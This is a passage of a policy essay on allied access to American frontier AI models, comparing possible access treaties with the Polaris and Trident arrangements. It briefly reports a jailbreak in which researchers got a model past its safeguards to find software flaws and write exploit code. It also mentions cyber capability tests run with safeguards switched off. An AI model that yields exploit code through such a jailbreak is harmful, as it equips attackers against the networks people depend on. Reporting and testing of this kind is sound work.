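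Holding a model's weights is the most secure kind of access, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and the supplier cannot switch it off from abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, but other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. AISI tests in 2025 put these open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and the gap later narrowed. The institute cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview (an earlier Mythos model) and GPT-5.5. An ally can therefore hold a somewhat older model securely, or use the newest one for as long as the supplier allows.

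### The agreements of 2024 and 2025

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Donelan's statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), presented the memorandum as a way for the two countries' new institutes to work together. In its own announcement, AISI also said that the institutes would "share model access", but it gave this only one sentence and did not explain how.

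The UK government's summary of the memorandum, in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), contains no such promise. The institutes "intend to" develop common testing methods, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which Britain could have tested anyway. They also intend to share information, but only as far as national laws and their contracts allow. For example, if a company let the American institute test a model in confidence, the memorandum would not entitle Britain to the results.

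The Technology Prosperity Deal, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* states that the two governments intend to promote exports of chips, data centres and models. They also want AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to better understand the most advanced models. The deal does not commit the United States to supply a model or to let Britain test one.

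The deal creates no legally binding obligations. Either government can leave it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The notice period protects only the programme of co-operation. Washington could restrict a model immediately without leaving the deal, because co-operation is subject to each country's own laws, including American export controls.

### The June suspension

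On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for giving the US government early access to new models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order does not mention allies, and it states that the part on this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

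Ten days later the government used a different authority, export controls, to compel Anthropic to restrict access. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It made no exception for allies such as Britain, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release, and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

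In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but other researchers could check its claim by repeating the test.

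AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but this did not protect British access because the decision was the US Commerce Department's alone.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The German broadcaster DW reported that he acted after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including detecting and addressing security problems proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It promised the US government earlier access to important models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

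The suspension lasted less than three weeks, probably in part because it hurt American customers as well. If a supplier could verify nationality, it could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, so Washington would face less domestic pressure to relent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls of this kind. Mythos 5 is already an example of a more selective restriction. The government restored access for a group of American organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

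The directive and its withdrawal are documented, but their motive is less certain. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets the directive partly as a display of power over Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon about the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The quarrel is on record, and Anthropic had sued over it, but that does not prove it influenced Lutnick's decision.

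### Britain's testers wait their turn

Anthropic launched its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time the institute had missed the early testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Similar American organisations had received the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The announcement did not cite any order forbidding the company to involve Britain.

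A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Trump had met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, in New York two days before Politico's report appeared.

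An unnamed American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. The official added that the United States went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security argument is reasonable, since early access gives a government time to fix the weaknesses in its networks that a model could be used to attack. But Britain has networks to fix too, and a delay leaves it less time to do so before release.

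The June order did not give the White House power to enforce such a request. But RUSI had already pointed out that the government could compel companies to do what they were supposedly volunteering to do, as the export directive had shown. Anthropic and OpenAI had strong reasons to comply without waiting for an order.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. Both the request and the reversal became public through press reports, so Britain had no published decision to rely on if the policy changed again.

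The institute's own work provided better evidence that access had resumed. AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its launch, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI supplied the model with its cyber safeguards switched off so the testers could see what it could do. The test is consistent with the reported reversal, but also with a rule that let American testers go first.

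The test shows the value of early access. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. After AISI published the results on 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

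AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models and says the institute expects to test other companies' models. It is therefore good evidence of renewed access to OpenAI's models, but not good evidence about access to Anthropic's.

| Event in 2026 | Who decided, and by what authority | How fast it took effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for the US government, 2 June | Trump, by executive order; companies take part voluntarily | Officials had 60 days to design the scheme | The order has no end date |
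| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lutnick, under export controls | Immediately | Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June |
| Mythos 5.1 withheld from AISI, 1 September | Anthropic, while co-ordinating with the US government; no published order | Before the launch | No announced end |
| Request that American testers go first, reported 24 September | Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico; no known legal force | Anthropic had apparently complied already | A reversal, reported on 11 October |
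| Permission to share with AISI again, reported 11 October | The Trump administration, according to the Telegraph; no published decision | AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model by 10 November | No reported end |

### How allies responded

European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France in June. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting settled nothing. Anthropic and the US government negotiated the restoration of access, and the allies had no formal part in the negotiation.

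The European Union has tried to make access to models for testing a legal requirement. Under its AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts, whereas AISI has relied on the companies' consent. The Act gives reluctant companies a reason to co-operate, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. A company facing an American export order and a European demand for the same model would have to disobey one of them or withdraw the model from Europe.

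Europe also wants more technology of its own. In June the European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes support for open-source AI and a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier models need. The Commission must have been preparing these measures well before Lutnick's letter, so the suspension did not cause them, though it strengthened the case for them.

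European customers were already worried about American suppliers before 2026. After Trump's tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. A lawsuit might help in a long dispute, but Anthropic's customers lost access within hours, and the suspension ended before most courts would have ruled.

A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The announcement does not show that they can match the leading American models, and RUSI doubts that such projects will bring full independence. But even a less capable model could be a useful reserve if its weights and the computers running it were in Britain.

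*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in October that the British government was also preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, although his AI task force had just told developers they must report security incidents. Butcher considered the restoration of early testing a big win for Britain but expected a fight over regulation to follow.

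## Which parts of the nuclear arrangement have a counterpart in AI?

Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador to Washington in 2025, wanted the two countries to work together on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. In an article for The Hill, *Tech partnership can make US, UK economies great again*, he cited the Manhattan Project and Polaris as precedents for a technology partnership, though he added, "We don't need another deterrent." In a speech that May, *Renewing the Transatlantic Alliance*, he said AI should be the "spearpoint" of the collaboration. By September he was calling for "technology partnerships as significant as the Mutual Defence Agreement", according to The Stack's *Trump's UK visit next week to bring nuclear-for-AI news, Mandelson says*.

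Mandelson concluded from the Manhattan Project and Polaris that joint work gives Britain and the United States an advantage over their rivals. The Manhattan Project was a joint effort, but Congress closed its results to Britain in 1946. Britain bought Polaris, and did so after building its own hydrogen bomb. That purchase linked the two countries by making Britain more dependent, whereas Mandelson said in the May speech that Britain must become "less dependent on America" in defence while remaining "inseparably linked" to it.

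Phil Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, an article for Chatham House's magazine The World Today, argues that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology but that accepting it reduces sovereignty. He argues that Britain can nonetheless develop AI without losing its autonomy or the alliance. Trident only partly supports this view, because Britain kept the alliance and the decision to fire but cannot replace the missile by itself.

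The proposal closest to the Polaris division of labour is in Defence Connect's *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question*. It recommends that allies secure a supply of American-designed chips and spend their own money on integrating systems, building applications and controlling their data.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) draws on other nuclear institutions to propose an inspection agency, a non-proliferation agreement for chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. He finds the nuclear comparison appealing because few companies make what frontier AI needs. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. His joint project resembles the wartime partnership more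 than the sale of Polaris. He acknowledges that the case for the project would weaken if better methods let developers build frontier models with much less computing power.

*Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the British think tank IPPR, describes a camp that wants Britain to accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can get. Harold Macmillan did roughly that at Nassau. IPPR itself wants Britain to pool its capabilities with other middle powers, because it doubts that Britain alone can control anything the rest of the world needs.

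### Matching the parts

Most of these writers compare relationships between countries. Comparing the technologies part by part is more speculative, but it helps show which kinds of dependence would carry over to AI. The closest counterpart to the missile is the base model, the general-purpose model that a company trains at great expense before anyone adapts it to a particular job.

| Nuclear part | Nearest AI counterpart | What matches | What fails |
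|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Base model | The ally avoids a large development cost | A missile only carries the weapon, while a base model does most of the work |
| Warhead | National adaptation and use | The ally makes it and can keep it secret | An adaptation is far easier to make and has little value without the model |
| Submarine | Domestic data centre | It stands on the ally's territory or sails under its flag | The Royal Navy owns its submarines, but a data centre in Britain may belong to an American company |
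| Shared missile pool | Supplier-run cloud | Supplier and ally draw on the same stock | The ally takes missiles away, while the model stays with the supplier |
| Aeroshell | Software interface | The ally's part has to fit the supplier's | Programmers can often rewrite an interface in weeks, while a new aeroshell takes years |

The comparison with the warhead is the weakest. If the Ministry of Defence trained an American model further on British intelligence reports, the result would contain British secrets, but nearly all its ability would come from the American model. Aldermaston, by contrast, makes the nuclear explosive itself, which is the most sensitive part of the system. An AI laboratory with a comparable role would have to train its own competitive base model.

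On that view, the chips correspond to the missile and the model to the warhead. A deal in which the United States supplied chips and Britain trained the model would be closer to Polaris than a deal for access to Claude or GPT would be. It would also support domestic development. An ally that accepted access instead of building its own models would give up the counterpart of the warhead, the part Britain always kept.

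A domestic data centre gives an ally less control than a submarine does. When the Technology Prosperity Deal was announced, Microsoft promised £22 billion of investment in Britain and Google £5 billion, according to the University of Cambridge policy brief *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (ai@cam, 2025). American law and American head offices would still have some control over such data centres. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026) adds that even a system on British computers is not under British control if Britain cannot test how it behaves in real conditions. The Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects to check. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) points out that governments also struggle to check the systems they use in hospitals and welfare offices without the models' weights.

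The shared missile pool protects Britain because the Americans select Britain's missiles at random. A cloud supplier, by contrast, knows which customer is making each request, so it can slow down one account, give it an older model or close it without affecting other customers. The Bennett School of Public Policy notes that American export controls, sanctions rules and cloud contracts explicitly reserve the right to end access.

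Software interfaces are the one part of this list where AI creates clearly less dependence than the nuclear arrangement. Britain's Astraea warhead has to fit the American Mk7 aeroshell, which ties it to an American timetable. If a hospital's software sends scan reports to one company's model, programmers can redirect them to another's. But doctors would then have to check that the new model was reliable enough, which could take longer than the programming.

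Britain also has a stronger position in testing AI than in testing missiles. It needs an American range to test-fire a Trident, but AISI tests American models with its own staff and on its own simulated networks. This work resembles the expert checking that Aldermaston's scientists offer their American colleagues. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Aldermaston has no right to any particular American secret either, though a treaty allows it to request one.

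### A cut-off after a day, a year and three years

Suppose the United States ended all supply and support overnight. The effect would depend on what the ally already held.

| Time after the cut-off | Missiles at sea | Weights in the ally's own data centre | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | No change | No change | The model is gone |
| One year | The force still works, without test firings or exchanges at Kings Bay | The model works as before, but free ones have probably overtaken it | The ally uses other models, if it has or can rent the computers |
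| Three years | Continuous patrols may be hard to sustain | The model is useful mainly for older, routine tasks | The ally is in much the same position as one that had held weights |

Hosted access is the first form of AI access to fail. ai@cam warns that AI dependencies can be "disrupted remotely and instantly", and this happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. ai@cam contrasts AI with vaccines, where having AstraZeneca as a manufacturer in Britain gave the country some protection when others restricted exports during the pandemic.

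An ally that held the weights would keep its model after a cut-off, but its lead over everyone else would soon disappear. Open-weight models lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests, so even if the ally held the world's best model at the cut-off, they would catch up with it in about that time. They would be 2 to 6 months ahead after one year and 26 to 30 months ahead after three. They might catch up sooner if the gap keeps narrowing, or later if they cannot match the latest jumps at the frontier.

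How much this matters depends on the task. A model that checks contracts well will continue to do so, but in cyber security, defenders with an old model face attackers with newer ones. Judging by AISI's tests of the two models, a government that had kept only GPT-5.6 Sol would probably miss weaknesses that an attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra could find.

Missiles keep their value longer than frontier AI models because cities do not become harder to hit every few months. When Moscow's defences did improve, Britain spent ten years developing the Chevaline upgrade to its Polaris missiles, which still had some deterrent value in the meantime. Trident would probably last a few years without American maintenance.

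Model weights that an ally already held would therefore help it most in the first year of a cut-off. After that, the ally would depend on its computers and engineers, which would let it run whatever model it could get next. ai@cam argues that AI capabilities cannot be "banked" because they improve through use. If an ally kept a model only for emergencies, few of its people would know how to run it when one came. The ally would also need replacement chips, which the same cut-off might block.

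### A product that private companies sell

The United States had no commercial reason to sell Polaris, but AI companies want foreign customers. This makes ordinary access much easier to arrange than a missile sale, and most users need no agreement between governments. But commercial access also makes a guarantee harder to write, because an ally might use a single AI model in hospitals, banks and military planning, whereas Trident has one purpose and a handful of crews. A cut-off would then disrupt much of the economy, which gives the supplier's government far more leverage than a delay in servicing missiles at Kings Bay.

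An ally would also need a continuing supply of computing capacity. Britain bought title to 58 missiles and needed no further supply until the next overhaul, but each answer from a hosted model uses computers that the company could have rented to someone else. A promise of access therefore means little unless it includes a share of the supplier's capacity.

Private ownership of AI models makes a British-style deal harder. Lockheed Martin builds Trident for the US Navy, and Britain's agreement is with the US government. In an AI agreement, Washington would be promising something that belongs to a company. Washington cannot always get the access it wants even for itself. During its quarrel with Anthropic in February 2026, the US military faced losing a model that it used across its operations and could not adequately replace, as techUK points out.

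An allied government therefore needs approval from both the company and Washington. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the institute's early access to models a "system of patronage" that depends on the companies and, officials suspect, on the US government too. Britain has signed non-binding memoranda directly with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia. ai@cam criticises such partnerships for giving Britain access without building British capacity, and recommends that they include joint development and knowledge transfer.

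### Weights that thieves can copy, and answers that rivals can learn from

In their risk of theft, model weights are more like the weapon designs shared under the 1958 agreement than like Trident missiles. A thief who copied the weights would have everything the supplier had, and the supplier might never find out. Stealing a missile would yield only that missile, and the US Navy would notice. Weapon designs have been stolen before, when Klaus Fuchs passed them to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Stolen weights would be easier to use than a stolen bomb design, though, because they need only computers, and building a bomb takes plutonium and a factory.

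A supplier has a strong reason to refuse to send weights abroad, because every extra site gives thieves another target. The suppliers' own security has been poor. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. An ally that wanted weights would have to show that it could protect them at least as well as the company that made them.

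Hosted access avoids that danger, but it lets a customer collect a model's answers and use them to train a rival model, a method called distillation. Firing a Trident missile teaches the Royal Navy very little about how to build one, whereas ordinary use of an AI model gives away some of the supplier's advantage. Suppliers therefore have reason to limit how much a customer asks and to watch for suspicious patterns. An allied intelligence service would not want an American company watching its questions. Distillation therefore makes a deal harder, although the answers an ally had already collected might help it after a cut-off.

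### Months instead of decades

The speed of AI development makes a supply agreement harder to negotiate and easier to evade. Trident II has served Britain for three decades and may serve for several more, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5. In 1963 the two governments turned the Nassau statement into a treaty in fifteen weeks, which was fast. Even at that pace, a treaty to supply a named AI model could be signed after the next model had come out.

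Britain had a slower version of this problem when the US Navy moved on from Polaris. An AI supplier could leave the ally with the old model and sell the new one only at home, without withdrawing anything. Within a year the ally would be no better off than a country with no agreement. But because the release cycle is short, a missed release need not do lasting damage. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but it was testing an unreleased OpenAI model ten weeks later.

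*We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) places AI after nuclear weapons and the space race in a series of contests for technological supremacy. The contests may be similar, but countries get value from the technologies in different ways. A nuclear missile can deter attack without ever being fired, so Britain can rely on an old one that it has tested only a few times. An AI model is valuable only when people use it, and they notice at once when it stops working.

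American consent is easier to get for AI than it was for nuclear missiles, but harder to rely on. In 1962 the United States worried that a British missile might draw it into a nuclear war. It has no such worry about an ally's law firm using AI to work on contracts. It has more reason to worry about models that can break into computer networks, because an ally might use them every day against targets the United States would prefer it to leave alone. A clause for AI modelled on Macmillan's supreme national interests clause would therefore have to cover many small decisions, instead of one grave decision that would probably never arise.

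### The fallback that Macmillan did not have

When the United States cancelled Skybolt, no other country could have sold Britain a comparable missile. An ally that loses access to American AI today can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers. That alternative makes a deal easier for the ally to accept, since it would lose less if it were cut off and could refuse bad terms. It also gives Washington a reason to offer good terms, because an American government would rather see British hospitals and ministries use American models than Chinese ones.

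The fallback has limits. Beijing cannot switch off downloaded weights, but they may contain flaws or hidden behaviour that users miss, so Britain would need its own testers even more. The developers could also keep their next model private. An open-weight model still needs chips, which the United States can restrict, so an ally planning to use this fallback would have to buy them in advance.

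## What would an AI access agreement need, and would allies give up their own models for it?

An ally that can download a good Chinese model for free will sign an access treaty only if it gets something better or more dependable. It would want a right to use the newest American models, with terms that prevent a single official in Washington from cancelling that right overnight. If the United States also wanted the ally to stop developing its own frontier models, it would have to offer more.

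### Nine clauses and their precedents

| Clause | What an AI treaty could provide | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Hosted access to the newest model, with reserved computing capacity, plus the weights of an older one | Missiles without warheads, which Britain takes to sea |
| Same version | The best model the company offers any customer | One production standard for both navies, and later a shared missile pool |
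| National use | The ally decides how to use the model, apart from listed exceptions | The supreme national interests proviso |
| Notice | A year's warning before withdrawal | A year for information under the 1958 agreement; none for missiles |
| Security | Protection of the weights, and no passing on without consent | Similar limits in both nuclear treaties |
| Payment | The commercial price plus a contribution to development | A 5 per cent levy for Polaris; a fixed $116 million for Trident II |
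| Duty on developers | The company must supply the ally | None |
| Forbearance | The ally trains no frontier model of its own | None in the British treaties |
| Verification | Inspectors check how the ally uses its chips | None in the British treaties; inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Belfield describes two ways a joint project could deliver its model. Members could use a central model over a network, or the project could send the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt the model for domestic users. He compares the second method to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under inspection. An ally could also combine the two, using the newest model over the network and keeping the previous model's weights in its own data centre. Thieves would gain less from stealing the older model, and the ally would have a model it could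 run immediately if its access were cut off.

Because new models come out every few months, the same-version clause would need a standing committee to deal with each release. The Polaris Sales Agreement (published by the UK government, 1963) similarly required the two governments to set up joint administrative arrangements promptly.

A notice period would have to bind the officials who can issue export orders. The June 2026 directive took effect at once, and a promise from the State Department would not have stopped the Commerce Department. Congress would probably have to write the notice period into law, and a later Congress could repeal it. Washington would also insist on an exception for emergencies, such as a flaw that let anyone use a model to attack hospitals. The ally's best protection would be a rule that emergency suspensions also apply to American customers, whose complaints would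 put pressure on Washington to end them quickly.

The Polaris agreement did not have to impose duties on private companies, because the US government bought the missiles and resold them to Britain. Washington could do the same with AI by buying computing capacity from a company and passing it on to allies. According to Belfield, the main law available is the Defense Production Act, which puts government orders ahead of other customers'. It is less suited to making a company hand over its model weights. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) give company control of the technology as one reason past arms control agreements are a poor template for AI.

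Allies have already accepted a mild version of the security clause. In November 2026 Britain, Japan, South Korea and others joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) quotes a promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The reported terms include no American promise of access in return.

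### A promise not to build, and how to check it

Britain never promised to stop making nuclear weapons, and American law reserved design help for an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own. Atoms for Peace, which Eisenhower launched in 1953, is a closer precedent for asking allies to forgo their own models. Under it, the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed to forgo military uses. Zelikow and colleagues describe an AI version in which the leading countries would share the benefits of safe AI systems with states that accepted safeguards on their own AI work. They take no position on the idea, and point out that Atoms for Peace had notable failures as well as successes.

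An ally without its own bomb could expect much less. Canada's defence agreement with the United States, published by the Government of Canada, allows exchanges of information and equipment but rules out transferring even the non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons.

A forbearance clause could limit the computing power that an ally used to train any one model. Inspectors could start with a register of advanced chips, but they would also have to check what the chips were doing, because the ally would need many of the same chips to run an American model as to train its own. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. The auditor learns nothing about the content of a chip's work, but a late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield also suggests chips that would start a large training run only after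 every party had approved it.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a general halt to dangerous AI development that would preserve access to current, safe applications. Allies might accept this more readily than a limit that applied only to customers.

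The harder problem is that the United States could end access in a day, while an ally whose engineers had left might need years to rebuild. A fair clause would let the ally keep a research team and enough chips to start again, and would release it from its promise as soon as access stopped. West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar terms, keeping its ability to enrich uranium.

### Would access be worth more than a domestic model?

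Before giving up its own models, an ally would have to believe that the treaty was worth more than a domestic model. In a simple calculation, the treaty's yearly value is the value of access minus fees and the expected loss from a cut-off (its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause). A domestic model's net value is its value minus the cost of developing it. Both access and a domestic model count only for what they add over the best free model.

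The figures below are illustrative, but the $10 billion for a domestic programme has some basis. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run in 2027 will cost $2.8 billion, excluding staff, and that the computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion. A developer may need several runs a year.

| Assumptions (billions of dollars a year) | Value of access | Fees | Chance of cut-off | Cost of cut-off | Net value of access | Value of domestic model | Its cost | Net value of domestic model |
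|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 3 | 10% | 50 | **12** | 14 | 10 | **4** |
| Cut-off more likely | 20 | 3 | 30% | 50 | **2** | 14 | 10 | **4** |
| Cut-off more damaging | 20 | 3 | 10% | 150 | **2** | 14 | 10 | **4** |
| Domestic model at half the cost | 20 | 3 | 10% | 50 | **12** | 14 | 5 | **9** |
| Free models nearly as good | 6 | 3 | 10% | 15 | **1.5** | 4 | 10 | **−6** |

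In the starting case, access is a better choice than a domestic model unless the expected loss from cut-offs reaches $13 billion a year. That would take a 26 per cent chance each year of a cut-off costing $50 billion, or a 10 per cent chance of one costing $130 billion. Halving the cost of a domestic model would not by itself make it the better choice.

The events of 2026 could suggest that the chance of a cut-off is already above 26 per cent, but its length matters as much as its likelihood. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* (2026) puts the June suspension at 18 days. At $20 billion a year, 18 days of access are worth about $1 billion. Losing that much every year would still not justify a $10 billion programme. A long cut-off that spread to every American supplier would be far more serious, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

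The calculation leaves out that a domestic model would also carry some risk of a cut-off, since it would probably run on American chips. But it also leaves out that the treaty itself would increase the danger. Once an ally had no alternative, a cut-off would hurt it more, and an American government would have more to gain by threatening one.

In the starting case, the ally would choose access over building its own model even without a treaty. It would give up nothing by promising not to build, and Washington would be making concessions for restraint it would have got anyway. The promise is worth seeking only from an ally that might otherwise build. Such an ally would be hard to persuade, because allies usually build when they doubt the supplier's reliability.

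### Britain, France, Germany and a state without an AI industry

Britain would give up little by promising not to train a frontier model, as long as it could keep its testers and researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts its industrial electricity prices at three times American levels, which makes training expensive. The British government's AI sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*), which would not pay for one leading training run at the 2027 price. Britain would still need protection against being cut off, because it relies so heavily on American technology.

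France has more to lose because Mistral, its leading AI company, already trains its own models, and a forbearance clause could mean closing or shrinking that business. French governments since de Gaulle have also assumed that American help may fail when it matters most, so they would assume a higher chance of a cut-off. Germany has accepted restraint before, but under the protection of American troops, which an AI treaty would not provide. The Next Web describes the alliance between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as a European hedge against dependence on American models.

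A state with little AI industry cannot realistically build its own models, so it will choose between paid access and free models. It would give up nothing by promising not to build its own, and the promise would therefore be worth almost nothing to Washington.

### Other ways to get access

Some advisers would negotiate access without promising to give up their own country's models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty will not erode in countries that deploy AI widely and negotiate their place in the global ecosystem. When a country depends heavily on a technology and has few options, the institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends protecting the most sensitive uses and making it easier to switch suppliers, rather than copying the technology at home.

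This would leave the country dependent on American goodwill. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that relying on closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day", and that the Technology Prosperity Deal is reportedly on hold. Supporters could cite RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, which argues that models near the frontier are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing and healthcare. If so, a cut-off would do less damage, but privileged access would also be worth less.

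IPPR proposes that Britain manage its dependence by pooling capabilities with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable. But the members' strengths are unequal. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories need, and it might prefer to keep that leverage for itself. Washington could also offer one member a separate deal. Still, the group could begin with projects that are useful even if it never gains much leverage. Chatham House suggests common cloud standards within NATO, which would make it easier for allies to change suppliers.

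Abecassis and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, that middle powers train frontier models together without the United States or China. They argue that countries can share the cost of training, which is large but doesn't rise with the number of people who later use the model. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than those two. They think joint training is the only option that would give members a competitive model and protect their sovereignty at a manageable cost.

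The American lead in computing makes this doubtful. By the proposal's own count, the United States had about 1,079,000 units of AI computing capacity in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The project would also need American chips at first, so Washington could slow it down. Costs may also rise faster than projected, since the proposal notes that the head of Anthropic expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. It argues that clever design can make up for some of the missing scale, and that even if the project fell short, its members would still have trained staff, data centres and good data.

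Belfield proposes a project that would include the United States. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and got access according to their contribution, while the United States kept first use. The American government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, so allies might pay for a project they could not control. Belfield rates it as less feasible than a private or purely American project. Members could object or withdraw their money and resources, but Macmillan secured a stronger right at Nassau, because Britain could withdraw and keep the missiles.

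In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, proposed a coalition of democracies modelled on an earlier agreement, the wartime Quebec Agreement. The coalition would support an American national project, according to *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his argument.

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) is a poor precedent for an AI access agreement. Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), after the McMahon Act had already cut Britain off. It was also less generous than its reputation suggests, because it promised "full and effective interchange" in scientific research but left information about large plants to ad hoc arrangements. A similar AI agreement might give an ally the research but leave it to negotiate separately for information on how to build the computing cluster.

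Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that governments can publish a new agreement and put it into law. Kannegieter (2024) questioned Aschenbrenner's assumptions about how soon AI would match human experts. AI has advanced quickly since then. But even if Aschenbrenner was right about the timing, a country winning an urgent race may see little reason to share.

### What would the United States gain, and who could bargain?

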